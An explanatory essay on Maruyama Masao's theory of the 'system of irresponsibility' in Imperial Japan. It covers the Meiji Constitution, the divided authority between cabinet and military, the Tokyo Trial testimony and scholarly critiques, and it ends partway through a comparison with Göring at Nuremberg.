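# The "system of irresponsibility" in Imperial Japan's road to war

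## Who held power in Imperial Japan

The political theorist Maruyama Masao proposed the "system of irresponsibility" (*musekinin no taikei*) to explain how Imperial Japan came to start a war that many of its own leaders doubted it could win. He did so in the late 1940s, around the time an Allied court in Tokyo tried the country's wartime leaders. In his account, the emperor, the cabinet, the army, the navy and the staffs in the field all took part in the decisions that led to war, but authority was so divided that no office-holder regarded those decisions as his own. Historians still dispute how much of this is true.

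Part of the dispute is about who, by law, could give an order, who had to agree to it, and who could stop it. The answers are fairly clear but complicated, because the arrangements developed piecemeal between the 1870s and the 1930s.

### The emperor and the constitution

Emperor Meiji promulgated Japan's first modern constitution on 11 February 1889, and it formally left almost all power with the emperor. In the National Diet Library's *The Constitution of the Empire of Japan*, an official English text, the emperor is "sacred and inviolable" (Article 3) and combines in himself the rights of sovereignty (Article 4). He has supreme command of the army and navy (Article 11), decides their organization and peacetime strength (Article 12), and declares war, makes peace and concludes treaties (Article 13).

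The emperor was not supposed to use these powers on his own initiative. Article 55 required the ministers of state to advise him and to answer for their advice, and no law, ordinance or rescript on affairs of state was valid without a minister's countersignature. According to United States Army Japan's *Japanese Monograph No. 45*, a history of the wartime high command that former Japanese staff officers wrote under Allied instruction, government ran in the emperor's name, but he did not openly make decisions, and his ministers took responsibility for his acts.

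Two gaps in the Meiji Constitution mattered later. Article 55 makes "the respective Ministers of State" individually answerable for their advice to the emperor, but no article creates a cabinet or a prime minister. Article 11 gives the emperor supreme command without naming anyone to advise him on it. The army and navy maintained that they, not the ministers, should give this advice. Supreme command thus came to mean control of military operations, which the army and navy staffs exercised in the emperor's name and outside the cabinet's authority.

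### What the cabinet could and could not order

The prime minister headed the cabinet but did not command it. *Reflection by Prime Minister* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru's statement on why the political system failed to stop the war, stresses that all ministers ranked as equals. In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, the historian Moriyama Atsushi calls the cabinet a weak institution because a single member could block any decision, and the whole cabinet had to resign if it failed to pass a resolution. The prime minister also could not dismiss a minister. To remove his foreign minister, Matsuoka Yōsuke, in July 1941, Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro resigned with his entire cabinet and formed a new one within days.

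The army and navy ministers were in a stronger position than the rest of the cabinet. They were senior officers who could go directly to the emperor without their colleagues' agreement, though custom and cabinet regulations obliged them to tell the prime minister afterward. An ordinance from the turn of the century also required them to be on the active list, which kept them under their service's discipline. A cabinet dropped that requirement in 1913 and another restored it in 1936, according to CHISE's *Ministry of War of Japan*. The army's three top office-holders (the minister, the chief of the general staff and the inspector general of training) together chose the next army minister. The prime minister could in theory reject their choice, but former officers writing for United States Army Japan admit that he had to accept it to form a cabinet.

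The Imperial Diet, Japan's parliament, had limited control over the army and navy through the annual budget. If the Diet refused to pass a budget, Article 71 of the constitution let the government reuse the previous year's. After 1937, most war spending went through a special account whose budget papers gave no breakdown.

A few advisers to the throne stood outside the cabinet. The Privy Council deliberated on important matters when the emperor consulted it. The Lord Keeper of the Privy Seal, a post Kido Kōichi held from 1940, was the emperor's closest political adviser at court. The *genrō*, the elder statesmen who had founded the regime, had also advised the throne in earlier years. They had no office under the constitution, but many had been soldiers, and Ishiba credits them with holding diplomacy, the military and the economy together until the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The last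 of them, Saionji Kinmochi, died in November 1940.

### Ministries and general staffs

Authority over each service was split between a ministry, which handled administration, including money, supply, weapons and mobilization, and a general staff, which drew up war plans and directed operations. In the army this split was older than the constitution. According to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR), the Army General Staff left the ministry in December 1878 and became an organ directly under the emperor. The navy's staff gained the same standing in 1893, leaving two separate commands with no officer above both. When the services had to act together, the two chiefs of staff negotiated a "central agreement", but most orders remained purely army or navy affairs.

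The government had little to do with the army's operational orders. Under the army's ordinance of 1889, JACAR explains, the chief of the general staff took an order to the emperor for approval. He then passed it to the army minister for execution in peacetime, but in wartime it went straight to the commanders.

Some questions concerned both sides, above all the size of the forces, which was a matter of both strategy and money. For a long time governments treated these questions as ministers' business under Article 12, but the services gradually widened what they counted as supreme command. When the cabinet agreed to limits on warships in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the opposition Seiyūkai party joined parts of the navy in attacking the treaty as an interference with supreme command. The government barely managed to ratify it. Civilian politicians seeking party advantage had thus helped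 promote the doctrine that later shut civilians out of military policy.

A field army was a large force stationed or fighting outside Japan under its own commander and staff. The most important here is the Kwantung Army, which dated from April 1919 and guarded Japan's leased territory and railway in southern Manchuria. According to JACAR, its commander was directly subordinate to the emperor and took guidance from the chief of the general staff on operations and mobilization plans. In operations, he answered to neither the army minister nor the prime minister. But he could not report to the emperor himself, and his recommendations went through the chief of the general staff in Tokyo.

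### Three bodies for joining the pieces

War made coordination urgent, and from 1937 Japan tried to supply it with committees.

Imperial General Headquarters was the highest organ of supreme command in wartime. Japan had set one up for its wars with China in 1894 and Russia in 1904. It set up another in the palace on 20 November 1937, and this one lasted until September 1945, according to JACAR. A military ordinance gave it a clear legal basis. Its members were the two chiefs of staff, the army and navy ministers, and specially appointed officers. Its founders considered adding the prime minister but decided this would be unwise. Its army and navy sections were in substance the two general staffs under another name.

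The Liaison Conference brought Imperial General Headquarters together with the government. It first met on 24 November 1937, lapsed in early 1938, and was revived under Konoe in 1940. Its members were the prime minister, the army and navy ministers, the two chiefs of staff, and other ministers as needed, and they agreed on national policy there in 1941. According to JACAR, the deputy chiefs in practice attended instead of the chiefs. By 1941, however, the chiefs themselves were attending and arguing. The heads of the army and navy ministries' military affairs bureaus and the chief cabinet secretary served as the conference's secretaries.

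It had no basis in law. The government and the high command had agreed to hold it, and the cabinet had to formally approve its conclusions before the government could carry them out. It had no chairman with the power to overrule the others, so it could act only by agreement. The former staff officers nevertheless describe its members as jointly and individually responsible for carrying out its decisions.

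The Imperial Conference was the formal session before the emperor that ratified what a Liaison Conference had agreed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Japanese Policy and Strategy Mid War* (1959) describes it as the same meeting with the addition of the emperor and the president of the Privy Council. Except when they decided to surrender in August 1945, those present had always reached agreement beforehand and never changed anything during the session. Although the conference was the most solemn occasion in the state, its decisions were not in themselves decisions of the state, according to JACAR. They also had to go through the cabinet or another competent body.

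These were the men in the main posts during the months before the war.

| Post | July to October 1941 | From 18 October 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Konoe Fumimaro | Tōjō Hideki |
| Foreign minister | Toyoda Teijirō | Tōgō Shigenori |
| Army minister | Tōjō Hideki | Tōjō Hideki |
| Navy minister | Oikawa Koshirō | Shimada Shigetarō |
| Finance minister | Ogura Masatsune | Kaya Okinori |
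| President of the Planning Board | Suzuki Teiichi | Suzuki Teiichi |
| Chief of the Army General Staff | Sugiyama Hajime | Sugiyama Hajime |
| Chief of the Navy General Staff | Nagano Osami | Nagano Osami |
| President of the Privy Council | Hara Yoshimichi | Hara Yoshimichi |

A change of cabinet did not touch the chiefs of staff. They were not part of it.

### An example: withdrawing troops from China

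In October 1941, Prime Minister Konoe more or less wanted to bring troops home from China, and a withdrawal was the main thing the United States wanted from Japan.

In the cabinet, the army minister could refuse to agree to a decision. The prime minister could try to persuade him but could not dismiss him, and if the deadlock lasted, the cabinet fell. The next prime minister would also need an army minister, and would have to take the man the army offered.

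Suppose instead that the army minister agreed. The chief of the general staff controlled the sending and recall of forces overseas, and the cabinet had no authority to give him orders. He would have to draft the withdrawal order and take it to the emperor. If he objected, he would have to be won over at the Liaison Conference, where the navy's minister and chief of staff also had to consent. After an Imperial Conference and a formal cabinet decision, the order would go to the commander in China. He had no legal right to refuse it, although field army officers in Manchuria had already acted without permission in 1931.

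By the letter of Articles 11 and 13, the emperor could have ordered the withdrawal himself, and Konoe had hoped to use this power. In August 1941 he proposed a personal meeting with President Roosevelt, which never took place. If the two leaders reached a compromise, Konoe planned to contact the emperor at once and obtain an imperial edict to silence the opposition at home. Moriyama considers this plan revolutionary because it bypassed the weakness in the system.

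Konoe resorted to persuasion. According to JACAR, he called four ministers to a private residence in Ogikubo on 12 October, where he and Toyoda suggested withdrawing from China to reach a settlement. Tōjō strongly opposed the idea. Within a week the cabinet had fallen and Tōjō was prime minister.

Several men could block a withdrawal, and no one below the emperor could order it over their objections. Under the same rules, one stubborn minister could also have held up a war with the United States, at least until the cabinet fell. Vetoes favor whatever is already under way, which in China was an occupation, but they do not explain why so many people who could have refused a new war agreed to it.

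### Chronology, 1931 to 1945

The entries for 1941 draw on JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*. Dates are Japanese time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1931 | Kwantung Army officers stage an explosion on the railway they guard and use it as a pretext to seize Manchuria, without the cabinet's approval. |
| May 1932 | Young naval officers kill Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. Cabinets led by political parties come to an end. |
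| February 1936 | Young army officers lead troops into central Tokyo and murder senior statesmen. The coup fails. |
| July 1937 | A clash near Beijing grows into full-scale war with China. |
| December 1937 | Japanese troops take Nanjing and massacre prisoners and civilians. |
| May to September 1939 | The Kwantung Army loses a border war with Soviet and Mongolian forces at Nomonhan. |
| September 1940 | Japan moves troops into northern French Indochina and signs the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. |
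| 22 June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union, with which Japan had signed a neutrality pact in April. |
| 2 July 1941 | An Imperial Conference approves the stationing of troops in southern Indochina. |
| July and August 1941 | Japanese troops move in. The United States freezes Japanese assets and in effect cuts off oil. |
| 6 September 1941 | An Imperial Conference resolves to prepare for war by late October while talks with Washington continue. |
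| 18 October 1941 | Tōjō forms a cabinet. |
| 5 November 1941 | An Imperial Conference approves two last proposals to the United States. |
| 1 December 1941 | An Imperial Conference decides on war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. |
| 8 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and British Malaya. |
| June 1942 | The navy loses four aircraft carriers at Midway. |
| August 1942 to February 1943 | Japan fights for Guadalcanal and finally evacuates it. |
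| March to July 1944 | An offensive from Burma toward Imphal, in India, ends in disaster. |
| July 1944 | Saipan falls and Tōjō resigns. |
| October 1944 | American forces land on Leyte in the Philippines. |
| April to June 1945 | American forces take Okinawa. |
| August 1945 | The United States drops two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union enters the war. On 14 August, at the last Imperial Conference, the emperor decides to accept the Allied terms. |
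| 2 September 1945 | Japan signs the surrender. |

### The Tokyo Trial

The Tokyo Trial, officially the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, opened on 3 May 1946 and closed on 12 November 1948. Judges from eleven Allied countries tried 28 Japanese leaders, mostly generals, admirals, ministers and diplomats. The prosecutors did not charge the emperor. They knew little about how the Japanese government had worked, and few of its leaders other than Tōjō were well known abroad, so they chose defendants partly to represent particular organizations and events.

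The judges convicted 25 of the 28 defendants. Matsuoka and Nagano died of illness during the trial, and the court dropped the case against the nationalist writer Ōkawa Shūmei because of his mental condition. The judges sentenced seven men to death, including Tōjō, and 16 to life imprisonment. Tōgō received 20 years, and the diplomat Shigemitsu Mamoru received seven years.

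## What Maruyama meant by a system of irresponsibility

Maruyama read the transcripts of the Tokyo trial for an essay he published in 1949, and noticed that hardly any of the defendants seemed to regard the war as his own decision. He had said much the same about Japan's leaders early in 1946, before the trial opened, and he returned to the subject in 1957. He never set out the whole theory in one place.

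### The author and his essays

Maruyama (1914–1996) was a journalist's son from Osaka who graduated from the law faculty of Tokyo Imperial University in 1937. He wanted to study European political thought, but his teacher Nanbara Shigeru steered him toward Japan's own. He did academic work until 1944, when the army conscripted him at 30. He trained in Korea and was sent in 1945 to Hiroshima, where he survived the atomic bomb. *Defeat and the Intellectual Culture of Postwar Japan* (Kersten, 2002) recounts that the army had him photograph the aftermath and that he did not speak of it publicly for twenty years.

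Maruyama was teaching again by September 1945. Early the next year, the editor of a new magazine, *Sekai*, asked him for an article, which became "Theory and Psychology of Ultra-Nationalism". *Masao Maruyama's Perspective of Shinto Religion* (Inoue, 2016) quotes his later recollection that writing it ended an attachment to Emperor Hirohito and the modern emperor system that he had felt since middle school, after half a year of brooding following the defeat.

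Maruyama used the phrase "system of irresponsibility" in the 1949 essay, "Thought and Behaviour Patterns of Japan's Wartime Leaders". For it he drew on the Tokyo trial transcripts, which did not appear in print until 1968. Before then only people connected with the trial had copies, so for almost twenty years few readers could check his quotations. According to Ushimura Kei's *東條英機の東京裁判* ("The Tokyo Trial of Tōjō Hideki", 2018), Maruyama borrowed a set from Kainō Michitaka, a law professor who had helped defend Suzuki Teiichi, the former president of the Planning Board. The third essay, "Nihon no shisō" ("Japanese Thought"), came out in 1957 and gave its title to a book in 1961.

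In the preface to the English edition of his essays, Maruyama admits that he treated Japanese society more as a pathologist than as a physiologist, and explains that scholars after the defeat wanted to know what inside Japan had driven it into a disastrous war. Izumi (2013), in *The Political Philosophy of Maruyama Masao*, cites a conversation from the 1980s in which Maruyama said that he kept nagging about responsibility "for tactical reasons". He wanted to counter Japanese habits of thought, and he admitted that this made him sound more radical than he intended. This helps explain some of his sweeping statements about "the Japanese", but it doesn't make them any better supported.

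### Closeness to the emperor

The 1946 essay starts by comparing Japan with Europe. In the sociologist Ronald Dore's summary, from his New Left Review piece on the English edition, centuries of conflict between church and state had left Europeans with the idea that some things, above all private belief and morality, were none of the government's business. Japan had no such history. The state founded in the Meiji period laid down both the constitution and, through the emperor's rescripts, the personal morality of a good subject.

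Maruyama thought this went further than the absolutism of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. For Hobbes, the sovereign's command makes the law, and nothing is just or unjust before it. In the Japanese doctrine, the emperor did not have to decide what was right because he already embodied it. Whatever the state did was therefore right, and there was no moral rule outside the state by which to judge it wrong.

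In the later parts of the essay, which Hokkaido University's *第七回講義* ("Seventh Lecture") reprints for students, Maruyama argued that if all value comes from the emperor, a man's worth depends on how close he stands to him. An official then cares less about whether an act is legal than about the presence of someone closer to the throne. Law becomes something that superiors demand of inferiors. Maruyama's example is the army's elaborate rules for barracks life, which officers applied more strictly the lower the rank.

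Closeness to the emperor also fed rivalry between offices. During his army training in Korea, Maruyama had to recite almost daily a line from the field manual describing the infantry as the army's main arm. He remembered a senior private bawling, not entirely seriously, that "army" here included the navy, so the infantry outranked the navy too. Maruyama saw the same attitude at the top. He rejected the common description of Japanese officials as "feudal" for guarding their own territory. A feudal lord shuts himself up in a closed domain, he argued, while a Japanese ministry or service claimed a direct line to the highest authority and was always tempted to identify itself with it, which led it to extend its reach. The army kept civilians out of matters of supreme command and, in the name of total war, claimed a say in everything else.

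Maruyama also claimed that this order changed how leaders understood their own acts. Everyone in it takes direction from above and gives direction to those below, and nobody thinks of himself as choosing freely. Maruyama allowed that the military and the bureaucracy may well have exercised a dictatorship "as a fact or as a social result", but he argued that they lacked the consciousness of dictators, which would have brought a sense of responsibility.

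Maruyama's best piece of evidence is a wartime exchange. In February 1943 Kita Sōichirō, a member of a parliamentary committee, asked Tōjō whether the prime minister's new power to give instructions amounted to dictatorship. Tōjō answered that he was a humble subject no different from the committee members. He said that he shone only because the emperor's light fell on him, that without it he would be no better than a pebble, and that this made him quite unlike the dictators of Europe. Maruyama heard in the answer both pride at being so close to the throne and timidity at feeling its weight just above him. Tōjō was not on trial in 1943, so the statement is stronger evidence than anything he could have said in court. But he still had a reason to sound modest, because he was answering a suggestion that he had become a dictator.

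Maruyama supposed that the Nazi leaders must have known clearly that they had decided on war. In Japan he could find no one who was aware of having started it. In his view, the whole country had slid into war, vaguely pushed by something. An oligarchy ruled Japan, which was bad enough, but it was worse that the oligarchs did not know they formed one.

Dore accepted Maruyama's description but was not sure of the cause. It seemed to him that individuality disappeared into the group of equals as much as into the service of a higher power. He compared Japan's leaders to bees, which behave as they do because of the structure of the hive and not just the presence of a queen. If Maruyama is right, removing the emperor's sacred authority should have fixed much of the problem, whereas Dore's view implies that a committee of colleagues could behave the same way under any constitution.

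### Passing the pressure down

Maruyama thought that officials who felt directed from above relieved the pressure by putting it on the people below them. He called this the transfer of oppression. A superior bullies his subordinate, who takes it out on his own inferiors, and the system as a whole stays in balance. Maruyama took the idea from Fukuzawa Yukichi, the best-known advocate of Westernization in the Meiji period, who had compared it to collecting from your neighbor to the east the money you lent to your neighbor to the west.

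Maruyama also applied this idea to foreign policy. Western powers had put pressure on Japan since the 1850s, and almost as soon as Japan had a unified government, its leaders talked of invading Korea and sent troops to Taiwan. He used the same idea to explain atrocities. A private soldier had nobody beneath him in the barracks or at home, but abroad, as a member of the emperor's army, he stood above every civilian he met. Maruyama believed the accumulated pressure then burst out in China and the Philippines. He did not apply this explanation to crimes that soldiers committed in despair during the last months of the war or out of revenge.

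This theory is suggestive at most as an account of atrocities. Maruyama did not compare units or armies, and the theory explains little about killings that officers ordered. It is more useful for understanding responsibility. A man who sees himself mainly as someone under pressure will not easily see what he does to others as his own doing. Maruyama noticed this in reports of trials of prison-camp staff, where almost all the accused insisted that they had worked to improve conditions. He did not think they were all lying to save their lives. They had improved the facilities while also hitting and kicking the prisoners.

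### Why the chain did not end with the emperor

Maruyama argued that this chain did not end even with the emperor, who had nobody above him. The absolute monarchs of early modern Europe, he wrote, had thrown off medieval limits on their power and become the makers of political order, and so the first "free" persons of modern times. The Meiji emperor, by contrast, took power in the name of a return to the age of Jimmu, the legendary founder of the dynasty. He governed by the instructions of his ancestors, and even the constitution he granted his subjects was officially an account of principles they had handed down. Maruyama pictured the nation as concentric circles with the emperor at the center, then added that the center was a vertical line running back through all the earlier emperors. The reigning emperor could therefore also regard himself as carrying out something already settled.

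The U.S. Naval Institute article on wartime strategy treats the emperor more simply, describing him as the only point where civil and military authority met and as a man with "neither authority nor responsibility". For Maruyama, all authority flowed from the throne, so it mattered that the emperor did not treat that authority as his own to use. But Maruyama analyzes official doctrine, which can show that an emperor had ancestors to point to but not whether Hirohito thought of them at any given time in 1941.

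In 1949 Maruyama added that the emperor was the only person who could have united the competing authorities, but that he kept strictly to the role of a constitutional monarch until the surrender.

### Submission to faits accomplis

In his 1949 essay, Maruyama turned from doctrine to what the leaders said in court. He discussed the closing argument of Joseph Keenan, the American chief prosecutor, who complained that all 25 remaining defendants had told the court they had not wanted to bring about the war. When they could not deny that they had held high office and agreed to the policy, they said that no other course had been open to them. Keenan found this brazen, but Maruyama thought that many of them believed it.

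Maruyama contrasted the Japanese defendants with Hermann Göring, the most senior Nazi on trial at Nuremberg, who had said of the annexation of Austria that he must take one hundred percent of the responsibility. He wrote that the Japanese gave answers as slippery as eels and as vague as mist. Ushimura disputes the contrast and accuses Maruyama of tampering with the evidence for it. Maruyama spoke of the "smallness" of Japanese fascism, which he attributed to two habits of mind.

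He called the first submission to faits accomplis, which means treating what has already happened as binding, so that policy follows events. Three defendants illustrate it:

- Kido Kōichi, the emperor's closest adviser at court, was asked about the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. He had personally been against it, he said, but as a practical matter it would have been hard to refuse it outright.
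- Tōgō Shigenori, foreign minister when the war began, had been against the pact too. But things take their course, he told the court, and once a policy has become an established fact it is not at all simple to change. He had also praised the pact in a public speech, which he explained by saying that a foreign minister in his position had to talk that way.
- General Koiso Kuniaki, prime minister in 1944–45, faced a prosecutor who read him a list of policies that he claimed to have opposed, from the seizure of Manchuria to the war with the United States. Why had he gone on accepting high posts under governments that pursued them? Koiso replied that the Japanese way was to have one's own opinion, and then to work for the national policy once it had been decided.

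Koiso's answer is less strange than Maruyama makes it sound, because ministers in most cabinets argue in private and support the result in public. But that convention depends on someone having made the decision, and Koiso, Kido, Tōgō and their colleagues all described the decision as having come to them from elsewhere.

Maruyama traced this irresponsibility to how Japan's leaders understood reality. People ordinarily think of political reality as partly given and partly something they make every day. For Japan's leaders, he argued, it was what had already been made, or rather what had somehow come about, and being "realistic" meant giving in to it. Field officers could exploit this view. After they seized Manchuria in 1931, the cabinet could recognize the conquest or disown it, and it chose to recognize it. Inside the army, a bureau chief could tell his minister that a concession was impossible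 because the younger officers would not accept it, and the minister could tell the cabinet the same.

The Japanese word for juniors pushing their seniors around is *gekokujō*, "the low overcoming the high". Maruyama regarded it as the reverse side of the transfer of oppression. He thought that when people cannot organize openly from below, their pressure comes out as anonymous outbursts that nobody answers for. He called it a perverted form of democracy.

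### Retreat into jurisdiction

The other habit was retreat into jurisdiction, in which officials answered for a decision by saying that it lay outside their official powers. The purest example came from General Mutō Akira, who had headed the army ministry's Military Affairs Bureau. He explained that the army minister had to carry out cabinet decisions and needed an office to do the political paperwork. The bureau handled this political business, he said, but politics itself was not its concern. Yet the same post made him a secretary of the Liaison Conference.

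General Matsui Iwane gave a similar answer about Nanjing, which forces under his command had captured in December 1937. He told the court that he had authority over his armies' operations, but that the army and division commanders were responsible for discipline and he could only tell them his wishes. The judges sentenced both Matsui and Mutō to death.

Such statements were good legal defenses, and under the Meiji system they were sometimes accurate. Maruyama was interested in how the men switched between two roles. In office, a general or bureau chief claimed to speak for the emperor's army and pressed his view on everything from budgets to diplomacy. When someone asked him to answer for the result, he presented himself as a specialist who had only done his assigned work.

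Together, the two habits leave no one responsible for a decision. If Tōgō could not reverse the Tripartite Pact because others had already made it, and those others had only done their part within their own offices, then no one was responsible for the pact. Maruyama also described Tōgō's meeting with the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, on the morning of 8 December 1941. As Dore retells it, Tōgō handed over an extremely grave document, and the two men chatted amicably without mentioning its contents. Dore's explanation is that Tōgō hated unpleasantness. The story portrays a timid man well but proves little about who had decided on war, and much of the essay relies on similar character sketches.

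The larger difficulty is that the court testimony comes from men who were on trial for their lives, years after the event, and advised by lawyers. Defendants commonly plead that they had little power and no choice. Showing that Japan's leaders actually thought this way in 1941 requires evidence of what they said and wrote at the time.

### The portable shrine, the official and the outlaw

Maruyama ended the 1949 essay with three types of person. The first is the portable shrine (*mikoshi*), named after the shrine that a crowd carries on its shoulders at a festival. He has the highest authority and everybody honors him, but he mostly lets others move him. The official (*yakunin*), who carries the shrine, holds actual power and uses the shrine's prestige to govern everyone else. The outlaw (*muhōmono*), who has neither rank nor office, supplies the force. He is the plotter, the adventurer on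 the continent or the violent patriot.

The shrine ranks highest and the outlaw lowest, but Maruyama thought that the impulse for action usually came from the outlaw and moved upward. An outlaw creates an incident, officials feel they must deal with it and adopt it as policy, and the shrine gives it authority. The outlaw has no serious wish to govern and is happy to have caused a stir. The official can say that the outlaw forced him to act and the shrine authorized it.

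The same man could fill more than one of these roles during his career. Among the defendants at the Tokyo trial, Ōkawa Shūmei, a nationalist writer, and Hashimoto Kingorō, an army officer who had plotted coups in 1931, come closest to the outlaw. Most of the other defendants were officials. The emperor was the supreme shrine. Maruyama contrasted Japan, where respectable men stayed in charge and let outlaws push them, with Germany, where the outlaws had taken over the government themselves and governed with open contempt for respectable morality.

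The scheme explains how a small group could change a large state's course without seizing power. It does not easily account for someone like Tōjō, an official by temperament who was both prime minister and army minister and in February 1944 also became chief of the general staff.

### When everyone is responsible

In "Nihon no shisō" Maruyama described a country in which people took on far too much responsibility, and argued that this also produced irresponsibility.

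On 27 December 1923 a young radical named Nanba Daisuke shot at the crown prince, the future Emperor Hirohito, at Toranomon in Tokyo. The prince was unhurt, but the whole cabinet of Yamamoto Gonnohyōe resigned. The authorities dismissed many policemen, from the head of the Tokyo police down to constables who had guarded the route and could not have prevented the attack. Nanba's father gave up his seat in the Diet and shut himself in his house. His home village cancelled the New Year celebrations and went into mourning. The head of Nanba's old elementary school and his former class teacher resigned for having once had such a pupil. Maruyama took the story from Emil Lederer, a European economist who was teaching in Tokyo at the time and could hardly believe it.

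Nobody on this list, apart perhaps from some of the police, had any control over what Nanba did. They resigned because they were connected to something terrible that had happened to the throne. This kind of responsibility has no limits, and it does not depend on what a person decided or could have stopped.

Maruyama then connected it with the constitution. Ministers had to "assist" the emperor (*hohitsu*), which in practice meant guessing what he wanted and determining the content of that wish through their advice. The adviser could say that he had only served the emperor's will, while the emperor had only accepted advice. The system also relied on the *genrō*, the elder statesmen, to coordinate its parts. Maruyama saw in this a preference for vague mutual support, like men carrying a shrine together, over making clear who decides. He wrote that in such a mechanism the strict ethic of unlimited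 responsibility can always turn into enormous irresponsibility.

Holding someone responsible ordinarily means singling out whoever caused the harm, such as the driver in an accident rather than the passengers. If a schoolteacher must resign over a shot fired years after the boy left his class, resignation no longer shows who could have prevented it. Everybody has atoned, and no one has to explain how the attack happened or what to change. This is a single case concerning the emperor's safety, and it does not establish that Japanese officials treated failed policies the same way. But it does answer the common objection that a culture in which people so readily resigned and apologized can't have been irresponsible.

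### The thesis in numbered premises

Put together, the three essays make roughly this argument:

1. All legitimate public authority in Imperial Japan came from the emperor, and an office drew its standing from its closeness to him.
2. Office-holders therefore understood their acts as service to someone above them and not as their own choices.
3. The emperor did not close the chain. Doctrine presented him as the heir of his ancestors, and in practice he normally acted on advice.
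4. The highest offices stood side by side, each with its own link to the throne, and no one below the emperor could overrule them all.
5. When these men had to choose, they treated what others had already done as binding. When they had to answer for a choice, they pointed to the limits of their office.
6. So the state could take very large decisions, including the decision for war in 1941, that none of the participants owned.

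A person owned a decision in this sense only if he had the authority to approve or reject it, he treated the choice as his own, and others could hold him accountable for it.

The first and fourth premises rest on law and official doctrine and are fairly well supported. The third is sound on doctrine but leaves open how the emperor actually behaved. The second and fifth are about what people thought, and Maruyama supports them with a few striking statements from a few men. The conclusion also goes further than the premises strictly allow, because they describe a general tendency, which can have exceptions. If even one person with the power to refuse thought hard in the autumn of 1941 and knowingly chose war, and others could call him to account for it, then the conclusion is false about the most important decision, even if it is true about many lesser ones.

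### Three meanings of "irresponsible"

Maruyama used one word for three different failings, and the case for each needs different evidence.

An official may have lacked the authority to decide, as Mutō pleaded. One can test this plea by checking whose consent the rules required. Several of the leaders of 1941 could have blocked a war by withholding their consent, so they did have authority.

Or he may have had the authority to decide but no sense of having done so. This is the central claim of Maruyama's theory, and it is how he interpreted Koiso's answer. Whether it is true may vary from one man to the next. Because the claim is about a state of mind, minutes, diaries and letters from the time are better evidence than later testimony. A man may also agree to something knowingly and later come to feel that he was swept along.

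The last possibility is that he had no one to answer to. Maruyama's case for this is strong and does not depend on psychology. The joint responsibility of the Liaison Conference's members meant little in practice because no Japanese body could make them explain themselves. The chiefs of staff answered only to the emperor, who answered to nobody.

These failings can occur separately. A junior clerk has no authority to decide but answers to many people, while an absolute king has full authority and knows that he is deciding, but answers to nobody. Maruyama tends to shift between meanings of irresponsibility, so evidence that the constitution was badly designed seems to confirm a theory about the minds of the men who worked under it.

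Kersten objects, on different grounds, that Maruyama explains irresponsibility more than he assigns responsibility, and that he treats the war as an act of the state in which ordinary people had no active part. Yet he wanted those same people to become responsible citizens of a democracy, and it is hard to see where they would have learned responsibility if they had been only victims during the war. Maruyama addressed part of this problem in a 1956 essay on gaps in the debate about war responsibility.

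### Dictatorship, conspiracy and delegation

In a dictatorship, one person has the final say. People could dispute who knew what under Hitler, but not that his will was decisive. Maruyama denied that Japan had a dictator, but he was not defending the regime, which he called fascist and did not think mild. Some writers still call it a dictatorship. Stevens's *Arendt and Maruyama*, which compares Maruyama's work with Hannah Arendt's theory of totalitarianism, refers to "General Tōjō's dictatorship" lasting until August 1945, though Tōjō had fallen from power in July 1944. His fall supports Maruyama's view, since he had gathered more offices than any previous prime minister and still lost them all when Saipan fell. Ushimura, a critic of Maruyama, agrees that Tōjō could not have been a dictator, because seniority mattered in the army and several generals senior to him, among them Hata Shunroku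 and Umezu Yoshijirō, were still on active service.

The Tokyo prosecutors charged Japan's leaders with conspiracy, alleging a common plan, reaching back to 1928, to wage wars of aggression. The men Maruyama describes worked at cross-purposes, told each other too little and often had no plan beyond the next conference. He did not conclude that the charge was simply wrong, however, and wrote that this very lack of planning drove the "conspiracy" forward. Izumi similarly writes that poor communication between rival agencies paradoxically turned into something like a joint conspiracy. To outsiders such as a Chinese villager or an American diplomat, a series of unplanned advances, each adopted by the government afterward, looks much like a plan.

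Ordinary delegation is the hardest thing to distinguish from Maruyama's system, because every large organization divides up work and most people in it answer for only a part. Someone who delegates a task sets its limits, can take it back, and remains answerable for the whole. A minister who leaves the building of a bridge to engineers still has to answer to parliament if it collapses. The cabinet had not delegated supreme command to the army and navy staffs, so no minister could take it back. The emperor had the legal power to do so, but he normally acted on the advice of the men who held it.

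## Whether the Tokyo Trial testimony supports him

In his 1949 essay, Maruyama contrasted the evasive defendants at Tokyo with Nazi leaders who accepted responsibility at Nuremberg. If the Germans were just as evasive, defeated leaders may simply defend themselves this way, and we can learn little about Japan from the Tokyo defendants' excuses.

Ushimura Kei, a professor at the International Research Center for Japanese Studies in Kyoto, rejects both halves of the contrast. In his 2018 lecture on Tōjō's trial, he accuses Maruyama of using only the material that suited him and of manipulating quotations from the transcripts to belittle the Japanese defendants.

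The charge of manipulation is more serious, but Ushimura's lecture doesn't prove it. He skips most of the Tokyo defendants at this point because he expects his audience to know less about Nuremberg, and he never prints any of Maruyama's quotations next to the original. His evidence that Maruyama quoted selectively is much stronger.

### What Göring accepted

Ushimura confirms that Göring took one hundred percent of the responsibility for annexing Austria. But Göring had also prepared a statement to read when the defendants entered their pleas in November 1945. The presiding judge stopped him from reading it, and the New York Times printed it the next day. In it he accepted full political responsibility for his own acts and orders. He refused responsibility for acts he had not known about and would never have approved, and for facts that nobody could have avoided. That last exception resembles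 the Japanese defendants' plea that they had had no other choice.

His testimony in March 1946 was similar. When the American chief prosecutor, Robert Jackson, asked whether he had intended to overthrow the Weimar Republic, Göring called it "my firm intention" (International Military Tribunal, 1947). Two days later he took full responsibility for the anti-Jewish decrees he had signed. *Goering takes blame for all anti-Jewish decrees he signed* (The Evening Star, 1946) reported that he also told the court that Joseph Goebbels and Heinrich Himmler had been more radical than he was on the Jewish question. He denied any part in the order to kill escaped prisoners of war, saying that Hitler gave it directly and Himmler carried it out over Göring's objections.

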